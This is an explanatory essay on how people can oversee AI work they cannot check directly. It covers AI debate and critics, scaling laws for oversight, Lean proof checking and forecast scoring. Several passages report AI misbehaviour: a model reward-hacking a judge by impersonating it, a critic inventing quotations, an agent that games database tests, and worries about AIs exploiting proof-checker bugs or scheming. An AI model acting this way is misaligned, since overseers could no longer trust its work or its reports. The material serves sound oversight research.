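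For example, the debaters might disagree about whether a very large number is prime. A quick test shows that it isn't, so it must have factors, but nobody knows a fast way to find them. The dishonest debater divides all the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. Both debaters know that at least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater would have to factor the number to say which.

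The honest debater can only tell the judge that there is a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is correct. Barnes and Christiano think a judge could learn to recognise the trick with prime numbers. But they could build obfuscated arguments for every physics question they studied, and they found no reliable way to tell these from honest arguments.

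Brown-Cohen and colleagues respond by changing the second debater's task. In their version, a prover splits its claim into subclaims and an estimator gives the probability that each one is true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimate is too low or too high. If the estimate is *p* and the outcome *z* is 1 for true and 0 for false, the prover earns *z* − *p* for saying "too low" and *p* − *z* for saying "too high".

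Suppose a false claim depends on ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither AI can tell which. The estimator gives each subclaim a probability of 0.9 and says that they can't all be true, so it rates the main claim as false. If the prover picks a subclaim and says "too low", it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, which averages zero, and saying "too high" also averages zero. The prover gains nothing by hiding the flaw, because the estimator can reject the main claim without finding it.

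Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can do this in general with computing power comparable to the prover's, as long as the prover uses only a few subclaims at a time. Their bound on the estimator's work grows at least eightfold with each extra subclaim.

The protocol can also reject a true claim if the argument for it is too fragile. If each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, where ρ measures how fragile the argument is. For example, if two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, a quarter of those positive findings would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. If each study has a 1% chance of error, the chance that the majority is wrong is at most 4%, even if the errors are correlated. A proof that needs all of its 100 steps has a ρ of 100, so a 1% chance of error in each step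 raises the bound to 100%, which gives no assurance that the proof is right.

In such cases the protocol rejects true and false arguments alike. That protects the judge from being fooled, but the judge also learns nothing. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments that are short or robust enough to check.

### People and AI models as judges

In October 2026, Carro, Mester and colleagues reported on 507 human judgments in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, which compared five experimental conditions. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well, such as supersonic aircraft. About half of the participants began with a false general belief about their subject. Each participant chose a statement, read arguments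 written by Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

In the main debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In consultancy, where a single AI argues for one answer and the judge can ask it questions, there was no gain. Carro and colleagues also gave the debates to AI judges:

| Judge | Method | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
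| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant, while the fall for Claude Sonnet 4 was not. Carro and colleagues suggest that the AI judges had less to gain because they probably knew many of the facts from training. They also suspect debate works best when the gap between judge and debaters is moderate, but they did not vary the gap to test this.

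The human result is encouraging but modest. People who had read a debate still chose the false statement in more than four cases out of ten, compared with five out of ten for guessing. More confident judgments were more accurate. Among participants who had read a debate alone or before a group discussion, accuracy was 61.3% overall and 75.0% for judgments with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, but only 27.6% of judgments were that confident. Debate also helped groups that weighted their members' votes by confidence, raising their accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

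The comparison with consultancy may overstate the advantage of debate, since the consultant had to argue for the false statement in half of the sessions. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) avoided this problem in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* by having one AI propose its own answer to a programming problem or visual puzzle. A critic chose whether to agree, and a weaker AI judged whether the answer was right. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its answer without a critic.

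Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages a score for recognising right answers and one for recognising wrong answers, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. The critic improved this score on three of five model pairings, by 14.0 points on one, 15.7 on another, and either 7.3 or 14.0 on the third, depending on the judge's instructions. It made no clear difference on the other two.

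In the three successful pairings, the critic was better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge was when it saw only the answer, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In one unsuccessful pairing, the judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. With a critic, it mostly summarised what the critic had written. In all five pairings, the two conditions were either both met or both unmet, so the experiment can't show whether either would be enough alone.

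Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and leaving out the later rebuttals made no measurable difference. An overseer could therefore save money by asking for one independent critique instead of a full debate. When Elasky and colleagues tried a second consultant on programming problems, it did not close the gap, so the gain didn't come just from giving the judge more to read.

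### Training against a critic

A method that helps a judge grade finished answers may fail when developers use the grades for training, because the AI then learns what the judge rewards. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind by training a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model's verdicts as the reward.

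Without a critic, the model learned to exploit the judge by inserting comments that impersonated it. By 60% of the way through training, the model did this in almost every answer. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. Kenton and colleagues could detect this only because they had reference answers, which they kept out of training.

They then trained the model in two roles, as a solver and as a critic that received more reward when the judge rejected the solution. The judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. Accuracy also stayed near its peak, which matters when developers have no answer key to help them decide when to stop training.

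The critic could exploit the judge too. In early trials it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate, until the researchers limited it to 150 words. When they weakened the judge, the critic often invented quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply helped in that case, so rebuttals may be more useful for training a model than Elasky and colleagues found them to be for grading finished answers.

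### When the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often oversight succeeds as the overseen system becomes more capable than its overseer. They had language models play four games in which a guard tries to stop an opponent, and gave each model a separate Elo rating for each role. Under the Elo formula, a guard rated 200 points below its opponent in a game wins 24% of the time, and a guard rated 400 points below wins 9% of the time.

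A gap in general capability does not produce the same gap in every game. In debate, more capable debaters were hardly better at fooling the judge, while more capable judges were clearly better at judging. Engels and colleagues estimated these success rates for a gap of 400 points in general capability:

| Game | Oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Judging a debate | 51.7% |
| Finding the secret killer in the party game Mafia | 13.5% |
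| Finding a hidden backdoor in a program | 10.0% |
| Stopping an AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

These estimates already allow the overseer to bridge the gap in stages, where a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Smaller gaps are easier to bridge, but every stage has to succeed, so four stages with a 90% chance each would have only a 66% chance overall. The success rates fall further when the overseen system is stronger. The figure for debate also assumes that the debaters really oppose each other, but capable systems might cooperate to deceive the judge.

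### Asking the advisers to agree

Weak judges may do better if the AI systems try to settle their disagreement before the judge decides. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which two models look for the crux, meaning the premise or step that explains why their answers differ. They discuss it for up to five turns, and each can keep its answer or adopt the other's.

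Jiang and colleagues used difficult exam questions that only one of two models had answered correctly. Weaker AI judges averaged 62.1% accuracy with this method, compared with 57.0% after reading two separate arguments, 49.2% after a debate and 19.6% without help.

The judges contributed very little to that 62.1%. The two models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and the judge almost always accepted their answer. When both models settled on the wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap, the judge usually followed them. The stronger model in each pair was right 64.6% of the time before any discussion, so an overseer who knew which model was stronger could have done slightly better by using its first answer. The method also assumes that both models are trying to find the truth.

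### What the experiments had that an originated task lacks

All of these researchers knew the answers or outcomes they were testing for, so they could measure accuracy and tell when a method was safe to use. Elasky and colleagues recommend checking in advance that the critic is better than the judge, but an overseer needs cases with known answers from the same kind of work to do that. They leave open whether their result carries over to fuzzy tasks, and Kenton and colleagues say the most critical open question about debate training is whether it transfers to work without checkable answers.

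Suppose the agent-market monitor reports that a thousand trading agents colluded to raise prices. A critic replies that they were reacting to a news story. The monitor answers that prices began rising before the story appeared, which the judge can check by comparing two timestamps. But if the agents colluded without communicating, the monitor and the critic could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the collusion was harmful. Episodes the monitor doesn't report won't be debated at all unless the critic also looks for missed cases.

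### Ten papers with one shared assumption

A judge who gets every small question right still has to combine the answers. Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which AI agents do the research needed to decide whether the next, more capable AI is safe. This research would estimate the probability that the new AI is not scheming, or pursuing a hidden goal. They argue that this estimate could be badly wrong even if the research agents aren't trying to deceive anyone.

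AI errors may not look like human ones. An agent that designs a test for scheming might save it in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal its purpose to the AI under test. A human researcher is unlikely to do this, so a reviewer might not think to check for it.

Another reason is that training for approval removes the errors reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Suppose an agent's reports contain 100 errors, and reviewers would notice 80 of them. If training removes 76 of those 80, reviewers see only four errors and may think the work is nearly perfect, although 24 remain. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, for example, rewards rose while accuracy fell. Bowkis and colleagues don't measure whether AI research contains more hidden errors than human research, so that part of their case is still a prediction.

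Their last concern applies even if every paper is sound. In their example, AI agents produce ten papers that each suggest the new AI isn't scheming, but all ten depend on the same assumption about how AI systems work. Suppose the overseer starts with a 20% probability that the AI is scheming, or odds of 1 to 4, and each paper's result is twice as likely if the AI is safe as if it is scheming. If the papers were independent, together they would divide the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and the probability of scheming would fall to about 0.02%.

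Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared assumption is false, in which case a scheming AI would produce the same ten results as a safe one. The odds of scheming are then

¼ × (0.9 × 1/1,024 + 0.1) ≈ 0.025,

or a probability of about 2.5%. That is roughly 100 times the figure the overseer would get by treating the papers as independent. Another ten papers with the same assumption would only bring it down to 2.4%. A study that reduced the doubt about the assumption from 10% to 1% would bring it down to about 0.3%, so the overseer should fund that study first.

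In practice, the overseer may not know that the papers share an assumption. The papers may also share errors because the same model wrote them, or because the human reviewers have the same biases. Bowkis and colleagues argue that debate and similar methods don't yet handle these shared assumptions and errors well. Most of these methods combine the answers to small questions by simple logic, but a safety assessment has to combine probabilities that depend on one another in complicated ways.

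### Replies and proposed tests

Human researchers make shared mistakes too, and science has often recovered from them. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the ether, until experiments and Einstein's theory of special relativity led them to give it up. Bowkis and colleagues accept that repeated testing corrects many errors, but point out that it only works if people survive their mistakes. If a safety assessment is too optimistic, the first sign of the error may be a dangerous AI already in use. This reply is weaker for originated tasks where mistakes do little harm and are easy to see, because an overseer can learn from them.

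Some subtasks will still require judgment after the work is split up. Bowkis and colleagues reply that splitting helps as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole, though they don't know how often that is true of safety research. They suggest combining the results with Bayesian belief networks, diagrams that record which pieces of evidence depend on which others. Engineers have already proposed these for safety cases. A network can only include connections that someone has thought of, so an unnoticed shared assumption could still lead to errors in the combined result.

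Using less evidence would also simplify the connections. An agent could select a few key papers, but people would have to trust its selection. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent produce a few new studies that capture the findings of a large body of research. To score the new studies, a separate agent would read only those studies and try to predict the original papers' conclusions. This would test how much information the new studies preserve, but they could score well by repeating a mistake that the original papers share.

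Bowkis and colleagues propose several other experiments:

- People without the relevant expertise judge difficult work with AI help, and experts who know the answers score their verdicts.
- AI agents forecast sets of related events, which would test whether they can combine evidence that isn't independent.
- Agents continue real research projects from the original notes and code, and researchers compare their work with what people did.
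- One team has an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another team tries to find them with AI help.

For most of these tests, researchers need a substitute task whose answer they know, such as a research problem that people solved after the AI's training data ended. The experiment with hidden errors comes closest to the situation that worries Bowkis and colleagues, because reviewers would have to search a large body of work without knowing what was wrong. But planted errors may differ from accidental ones, just as planted cases of collusion may differ from real ones.

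## Proofs, designs and programs that can be checked directly

Judges can check some new work themselves, without the statistics, critics and debates they need for work they can't check. Someone looking for the factors of 8,051 by trial division may have to try 22 primes before reaching 83. Checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication, and the checker doesn't need to know how the factors were found or whether a person or a machine found them. People can oversee work like this without a precedent if they have an agreed criterion and a check that takes much less work than the search.

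### From one calculation to nine readers

AI systems solved several famous mathematical problems in 2026, and some of the answers were far harder to check than others. One of the easiest to check was the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns maps made of polynomials. For example, the map from (*x*, *y*) to (*x* + *y*², *y*) is undone by the map from (*u*, *v*) to (*u* − *v*², *v*). The Jacobian determinant of a map measures how much it stretches space around each point, and in this example it is 1 everywhere. The conjecture was that if the determinant is a nonzero constant, another polynomial map always undoes the first.

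By July 2026, a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. A reader can check such a counterexample by multiplying out the determinant to see that it is constant, then confirming that the map sends two different points to the same place. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that it is extremely quick to verify, and that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it.

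In May 2026, The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians had verified an internal OpenAI model's disproof of Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture. Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than *n*. No single calculation could settle this, because a disproof had to show that some arrangements keep exceeding that rate however large *n* becomes. To check it, a reader has to follow an argument about infinitely many arrangements.

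In November, Khanna, Putterman and Song posted a fast algorithm for finding minimum spanning trees, the sets of links that connect every point in a network with the lowest total weight. Here too, running the algorithm on a million networks would not show that it is fast on every network. The three wrote that AI had generated the main ideas and that their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify them. Simplifying a proof also makes it easier for the next reader to check.

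Careful reading is hard to do at scale. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once, and giving each paper nine readers would take about 6,500 readings. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, reports that three of the papers have been retracted because of a sign error. None of the three came with a proof that a computer could check.

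### Whether a computer's proof counts

In 1976, mathematicians had to decide for the first time whether to accept a famous proof that no person could read in full. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, of the University of Illinois, had proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. They supposed that some maps need a fifth colour, and considered the smallest of these. They showed that every map must contain at least one arrangement of regions from a list. But the smallest five-colour map can't contain any of these arrangements, because they could then turn a four-colouring of a smaller map into a four-colouring of the whole, so no such map exists. The list had well over a thousand arrangements, and a computer needed more than a thousand hours to check them.

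The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that anyone who accepted the four color theorem was relying on something like an experiment, since they had to trust that the computer had worked properly. But people make mistakes in long proofs too. In 1981 a student, Ulrich Schmidt, checked part of the argument and found a significant error in the work Appel and Haken had done by hand. They later repaired it.

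Nobody ruled on whether the proof of the four-color theorem counted, but doubts faded as other people redid the work. In the 1990s, Robertson, Sanders, Seymour and Thomas produced a simpler proof with 633 arrangements, which still needed a computer. In 2005, Georges Gonthier completed a version in which a computer checked the whole argument, including the parts people had previously done by hand.

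### What a proof checker checks

Gonthier's version was a formal proof, which Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes as a proof checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the fundamental rules of logic. Lean is the most popular program among mathematicians for checking proofs this way. A user writes a statement and its proof in Lean's language, and a small part of the program, the kernel, checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. The check is the same no matter who wrote the proof or how strange the argument is.

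Until recently, formal proofs took too much work for most people to write. According to Hales, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres took about 20 years of human work and ran to about 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that AI had written a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, in 11 days.

The Riemann hypothesis was the largest test of this kind of checking so far. It concerns the zeta function ζ(*s*), which is closely connected with the distribution of prime numbers. Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, states it as follows for every complex number *s*:

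ζ(*s*) = 0, *s* ∉ {−2, −4, −6, …}, *s* ≠ 1 ⟹ Re(*s*) = ½.

Here Re(*s*) is the real part of *s*. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic who had worked with the company's model Claude, released a proof as 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper to explain it. Within a day, volunteers had checked it against four questions from Buzzard's post. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) gives their answers, and *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records many of the individual checks.

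1. Does the formal statement say what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis? It belongs to Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people reported that it did. Sutherland compiled all 175,187 files without an error.
3. Does the code prove that statement and not a similar one? Volunteers put the statement in a separate file that depends only on Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that it matched the theorem Alpöge had proved.
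4. Is the proof valid? Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it. One took just over three minutes on a large computer and another about 28.

Sutherland also confirmed that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. This check would catch an AI that added the conclusion as an axiom and then "proved" it in one line. The volunteers ran the checkers on an exported copy of the proof that couldn't execute any code, in case the original contained something malicious.

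Not everyone has a computer that can check these proofs. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory. He told the company he couldn't make any claims until he had seen the code compile, and it lent him time on a machine with 96 processor cores. Sutherland's published instructions for rechecking the Riemann proof call for about 100 gigabytes of memory, which is more than many individuals have, though a university can supply it.

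### Mistakes in the checkers

A proof checker is a program and can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI help. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. Lean's kernel and a slightly out-of-date copy of nanoda, an independent checker, both accepted the disproof, but it was invalid. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, by Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), traces its acceptance to two unrelated bugs, one in each checker.

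A second checker is usually good protection because two programs are unlikely to have the same bug. That reasoning is weaker when a person or an AI may be searching for a proof that gets past both. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit Lean's bugs without being asked to, but he considers the worry serious enough to act on.

Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, doubts that independent checkers are worth the effort. He knew of no case in which one had caught a logical error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed, and he compares using them to towing a spare car everywhere when the spare breaks down too. Some evidence now favours them. After the Collatz episode, an OpenAI researcher used a specialised AI to look for further bugs in Lean's kernel and found several. De Moura reports that the independent checker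 nanoda caught all of them.

Developers have since proved that a checker itself works. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a checker with a proof that everything it accepts is consistent, provided that a version of set theory is consistent. Claude wrote both the checker and its proof under Breitner's close supervision. Because Claude also helped to produce the Riemann proof, an overseer might worry that con-leche would miss the same errors as Claude. But Lean's official kernel checked con-leche's proof, and nanoda, a separate program by another developer, also accepted the Riemann proof.

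This is another case of epistemic iteration, in which one imperfect checker helps establish a better one. The software that turns con-leche into a running program could still have bugs, so Breitner also had AI translate con-leche into a different programming language, and then proved that the translation follows the same method. People still have to trust the set theory and the hardware, but a false Riemann proof would now have to pass several quite different checks.

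### Reading the statement

Lean can't check whether a statement says what its author meant. Buzzard gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is at least 3. The Lean version allows *a*, *b* and *c* to be any natural numbers, which in Lean include zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false, although Lean accepts it as properly written.

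Someone would discover that mistake when they tried to prove the theorem and failed. A mistake that makes a statement too weak is more dangerous. If the author had accidentally restricted *n* to multiples of 4, the statement would be true and far easier to prove, and Lean would accept a proof of it. Only a reader who compared the statement with the real theorem would notice the mistake.

Checking that a formal statement is correct can take a lot of reading. An AI system from the company Axiom recently produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of a large part of algebra. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most complicated ones. He thinks the best evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom's code proves the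 theorem. If a definition had accidentally left a group out of the list, the theorem would be false and the proof should have failed. The proof is good evidence against that kind of mistake, but it is less help in ruling out definitions that make the theorem weaker.

Buzzard also found that about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code in OpenAI's October release had code that did not state the paper's main result. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the same paper. A reader who saw only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily think a computer had checked the proof of the conjecture.

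A formal proof can also establish a theorem without confirming the written argument for it. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares OpenAI's written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, with its formal version in Lean. It finds that the two do not correspond, but does not conclude that the written proof is wrong. *One question I'd ask every team building agents* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the differences: in one case the Lean version needed a stronger assumption and so established a weaker result, and in another it used different reasoning. If the formal statement is the intended one, its proof shows that the theorem is true, but someone who wants to reuse a step from the written proof still has to check that step.

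Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical writing is harder than the halting problem, which no computer program can solve in general. No program can therefore translate all texts perfectly, but people can still check a single statement carefully, as they did for the Riemann hypothesis.

### A database that stopped storing data

Programs can be easy to test too, but a test is rarely as strict as a formal proof. Lorica reports an example from the computer scientist Ion Stoica in which an AI agent made a simple database about six times faster. The new version passed its tests, but it had stopped storing anything. The agent had found a predictable pattern in the test data, so the program calculated each requested value from that pattern.

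Stoica and his colleagues distinguish two gaps behind failures like this, both forms of the specification gap. The requirement gap is the difference between what people want and what they write down. Nobody had written that the database must store whatever values its users supply. The model gap is the difference between the conditions people assume in testing and those in real use. "Model" here means a description of the surroundings, not an AI model. Real users save values that nobody could calculate from a pattern.

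Closing one gap can leave the other open. If the developers add the requirement that data must survive a power cut but keep the predictable test data, a program can still pass by calculating the answers instead of storing the data. Random test values would prevent this, but without the written requirement, a program that keeps everything in temporary memory would pass the new test.

A stricter check could partly help with the agent-market monitor. The overseer could describe the market mathematically and ask the monitor to prove that, under certain rules, no group of agents can hold the price of a product above a set limit. Lean could check the proof. The rules might still allow other harm, such as agents selling at a loss until smaller traders give up, which would be a requirement gap. There would be a model gap if the real agents could also make deals outside the market.

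Some reports of harm are easier to check than a report that nothing harmful happened. If the monitor reports that certain agents agreed to fix prices, it can include the messages and the trades that followed as evidence. No short piece of evidence can establish that nothing harmful happened, because that claim covers every trade in the market.

### Detectors that exist only in simulation

Engineers often check a new design by simulating it. In *Digital Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2025), Krenn, Drori and Adhikari had an AI search for new ways to arrange the lasers, mirrors and other parts of a gravitational-wave detector. For each arrangement, a simulation calculated how faint a wave the detector could pick up. They published more than 50 designs that outperformed the planned next generation of detectors in simulation, and could explain how some of the stranger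 ones work.

Physicists want more sensitive detectors, so the criterion was not in doubt. The physics in the simulation is also well tested, which makes these results much more credible than a score from an arbitrary benchmark. But the results depend on what the simulation includes, and searching through many designs can magnify the effect of small errors in it. Suppose 1,000 designs are equally good, and each one's simulated score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10%. The design with the highest score will on average look about 32% better than it is, because it is the one with the largest overestimate.

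A second simulation with different simplifications would help find such errors, as would a small prototype of the most unusual part. Both are much cheaper than building a full detector.

### Questions that people have left unanswered

Many questions have neither a formal checker nor a good simulation. *UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 500 such questions, which people had asked on the Stack Exchange websites and nobody had answered. Rules about age, views and votes reduced an initial pool of about 3 million questions to 33,916, language models then selected 7,685, and human reviewers chose the final 500. The questions range from mathematics and computer science to mythology and half-remembered science fiction novels.

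The language models kept a question only if it was clear, solvable in principle and likely to have an objective answer that someone could verify. UQ has no answer key, but this filter gives each question something close to a criterion for judging answers. It also removed most of the fuzzy questions that an overseer would find hardest to judge.

Nie and colleagues then built "validators", combinations of language models that look for reasons to reject an answer. They check the facts and logic, or work backwards from the answer to see if it fits the question, and they may repeat a check or require a unanimous vote. Validators are meant to rule out wrong answers before experts read the rest. Suppose 25 of 500 answers are right, and a validator passes 80% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Experts then have about 68 answers to read instead of 500, of which 20 are right and about 48 are wrong.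 They never see the other five right answers.

In 2025 the best model's answers passed validation on only 15% of the questions, and early human checks confirmed that some of the passing answers were correct. Models then were far weaker than today's, so the method is now more interesting than the score.

Nie and colleagues tested the validators on 500 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which have known answers. They found that as models improve, their ability to judge answers grows faster than their ability to produce them. That is encouraging, though a validator that rejects nearly everything will look accurate when most answers are wrong. Ansari and colleagues later found, when physicists reviewed the exam's physics questions, that its answer key was also less reliable than it looked. A validator chosen because it agreed with the key might have learned to reject some correct answers.

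### What a correct proof leaves open

Mathematicians know that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but they don't yet understand the proof. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". A written version of the proof runs to about 60,000 pages, according to Landymore (2026) in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

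In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that something counts as a proof only if people can share it, follow it and gain insight from it. The Lean code is not a proof by that definition, but the theorem is no less certain. The checks are enough for someone who only needs to know that the hypothesis holds, perhaps because another theorem depends on it. A number theorist who hopes to use the same ideas on a different problem needs an explanation. Tao has argued that mathematicians should give less credit for being first to prove something and more for what he calls "proof digestion", which includes explaining results and finding better proofs of them.

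A proof checker can't determine which theorems are worth proving. Lean will accept any valid proof, whether it proves that 2 + 2 = 4 or the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians have agreed for more than a century that the Riemann hypothesis is important, so nobody would have to decide that if an AI proved it. But when an AI poses a new question and then proves the answer, people still have to judge whether the question was worth asking.

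## Judging new work by its results

Anyone can check a weather forecast against the weather that follows, even though nobody can prove it right in advance. Results can likewise stand in for an expert's judgment, even when no expert understands how the work was done, and over time they build the track record that a new kind of task lacks. Someone still has to turn the results into a score, and an obvious score can rank useless work above good work.

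### Finley's tornado forecasts

In the spring of 1884, Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps issued tornado forecasts for 18 districts in the central and eastern United States, usually twice a day. Each forecast stated whether conditions in a district were favourable for tornadoes, generally over the next eight hours. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, adds up the results:

| | Tornado occurred | No tornado |
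|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 |
| Finley forecast none | 23 | 2,680 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6% of the time. The geologist G. K. Gilbert pointed out that someone who never forecast a tornado would have been right 98.2% of the time.

Finley did have skill. Tornadoes occurred on only 51 of the 2,803 occasions, so 100 random tornado forecasts would have been right about 1.8 times. Ebert and Milne (2022), in *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification*, note that his 28 hits were about 15 times as many. Gilbert proposed a score that subtracts the hits a random forecaster would get. With *a* hits, *b* false alarms, *c* misses and *r* hits expected by chance, it is

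(*a* − *r*) / (*a* + *b* + *c* − *r*) = (28 − 1.82) / (123 − 1.82) ≈ 0.22.

The philosopher C. S. Peirce imagined that an infallible forecaster had made a share *i* of the forecasts and that someone guessing at random had made the rest. If the guesser forecasts a tornado with probability *g*, the two together catch a share *i* + (1 − *i*)*g* of the tornadoes and raise false alarms on a share (1 − *i*)*g* of the other occasions. Subtracting one share from the other leaves *i*, which is Peirce's score:

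28/51 − 72/2,752 ≈ 0.52.

This is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, the same quantity J that measures how well a reviewer separates flawed alerts from sound ones.

A forecaster who never forecasts a tornado gets zero on both scores. But the two scores can disagree about forecasters who do have skill. Suppose a more cautious forecaster had caught 45 of the 51 tornadoes and raised 400 false alarms:

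| Forecaster | Accuracy | Gilbert's score | Peirce's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley | 96.6% | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| Never forecasts a tornado | 98.2% | 0 | 0 |
| Cautious forecaster (invented) | 85.5% | 0.08 | 0.74 |

The cautious forecaster catches 17 more tornadoes than Finley but raises 328 more false alarms, or about 19 for each extra tornado. Peirce's score rises by 1/51 for each extra hit and falls by 1/2,752 for each extra false alarm, so one extra hit offsets about 54 extra false alarms. Ebert and Milne argue that Peirce's is the only skill score in the literature suited to rare and severe events. A town that evacuates at every warning might still prefer Finley's forecasts. How many extra false alarms are worth accepting to catch one more tornado depends on what people lose from a false alarm and from a missed tornado, which the forecasting record doesn't show.

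The record was also incomplete. Finley counted a tornado only if someone reported a funnel-shaped cloud whose path lay clearly within the district, and he admitted that his 800 or so reporting stations could not cover the territory. A correct forecast therefore counted as a false alarm if the tornado crossed empty country.

### Scoring probabilities

A yes-or-no forecast hides how sure the forecaster was. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, introduced the Brier score to take this into account. Its original formula covers any number of possible outcomes:

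P = (1/*n*) Σᵢ Σⱼ (*f*ᵢⱼ − *E*ᵢⱼ)².

Here *n* is the number of occasions and *f*ᵢⱼ is the probability that the forecaster gave to outcome *j* on occasion *i*. *E*ᵢⱼ is 1 if that outcome occurred and 0 if it didn't. The score runs from 0 for perfect forecasts to 2 for certainty in the wrong outcome every time. The simpler version that Paleka and colleagues used counts only the probability of the event itself, which halves the score when there are only two possible outcomes.

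Brier wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by stating something they didn't believe. Suppose a forecaster thinks the chance of rain is 70%. With the halved version, the expected score for a forecast of *f* is

0.7(1 − *f*)² + 0.3*f*².

This is lowest at *f* = 0.7, where it comes to 0.21. A forecaster who claimed to be certain of rain would expect 0.30.

A low Brier score can still be as misleading as Finley's accuracy. A forecast of a 1.8% chance of a tornado on every one of Finley's occasions would have scored about 0.018, which looks very good. Brier therefore compared forecasters with someone who gives the same probability every time. In his example of ten forecasts, it rained three times and the forecaster scored 0.19, while forecasting 30% every time would have scored 0.42. For an originated task, nobody knows at first how often the event occurs, so an overseer can't make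 this comparison until results have come in.

### The longitude prize

People can disagree about results even when they fixed the measure decades in advance. Sailors can find their longitude by comparing local time, which they get from the sun, with the time at the port they left. The Earth turns one degree in four minutes, so a clock that is two minutes wrong makes the calculated longitude wrong by half a degree.

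The Longitude Act of 1714 offered £10,000 for a method of finding longitude at sea accurate to within one degree, or 60 geographical miles. The reward rose to £15,000 for accuracy within two thirds of that distance and £20,000 for accuracy within half of it, as Royal Museums Greenwich's *Longitude Act 3* shows. The test was a voyage from Britain to the West Indies. On a six-week voyage, a clock could win the full reward only if its unexplained drift averaged less than three seconds a day.

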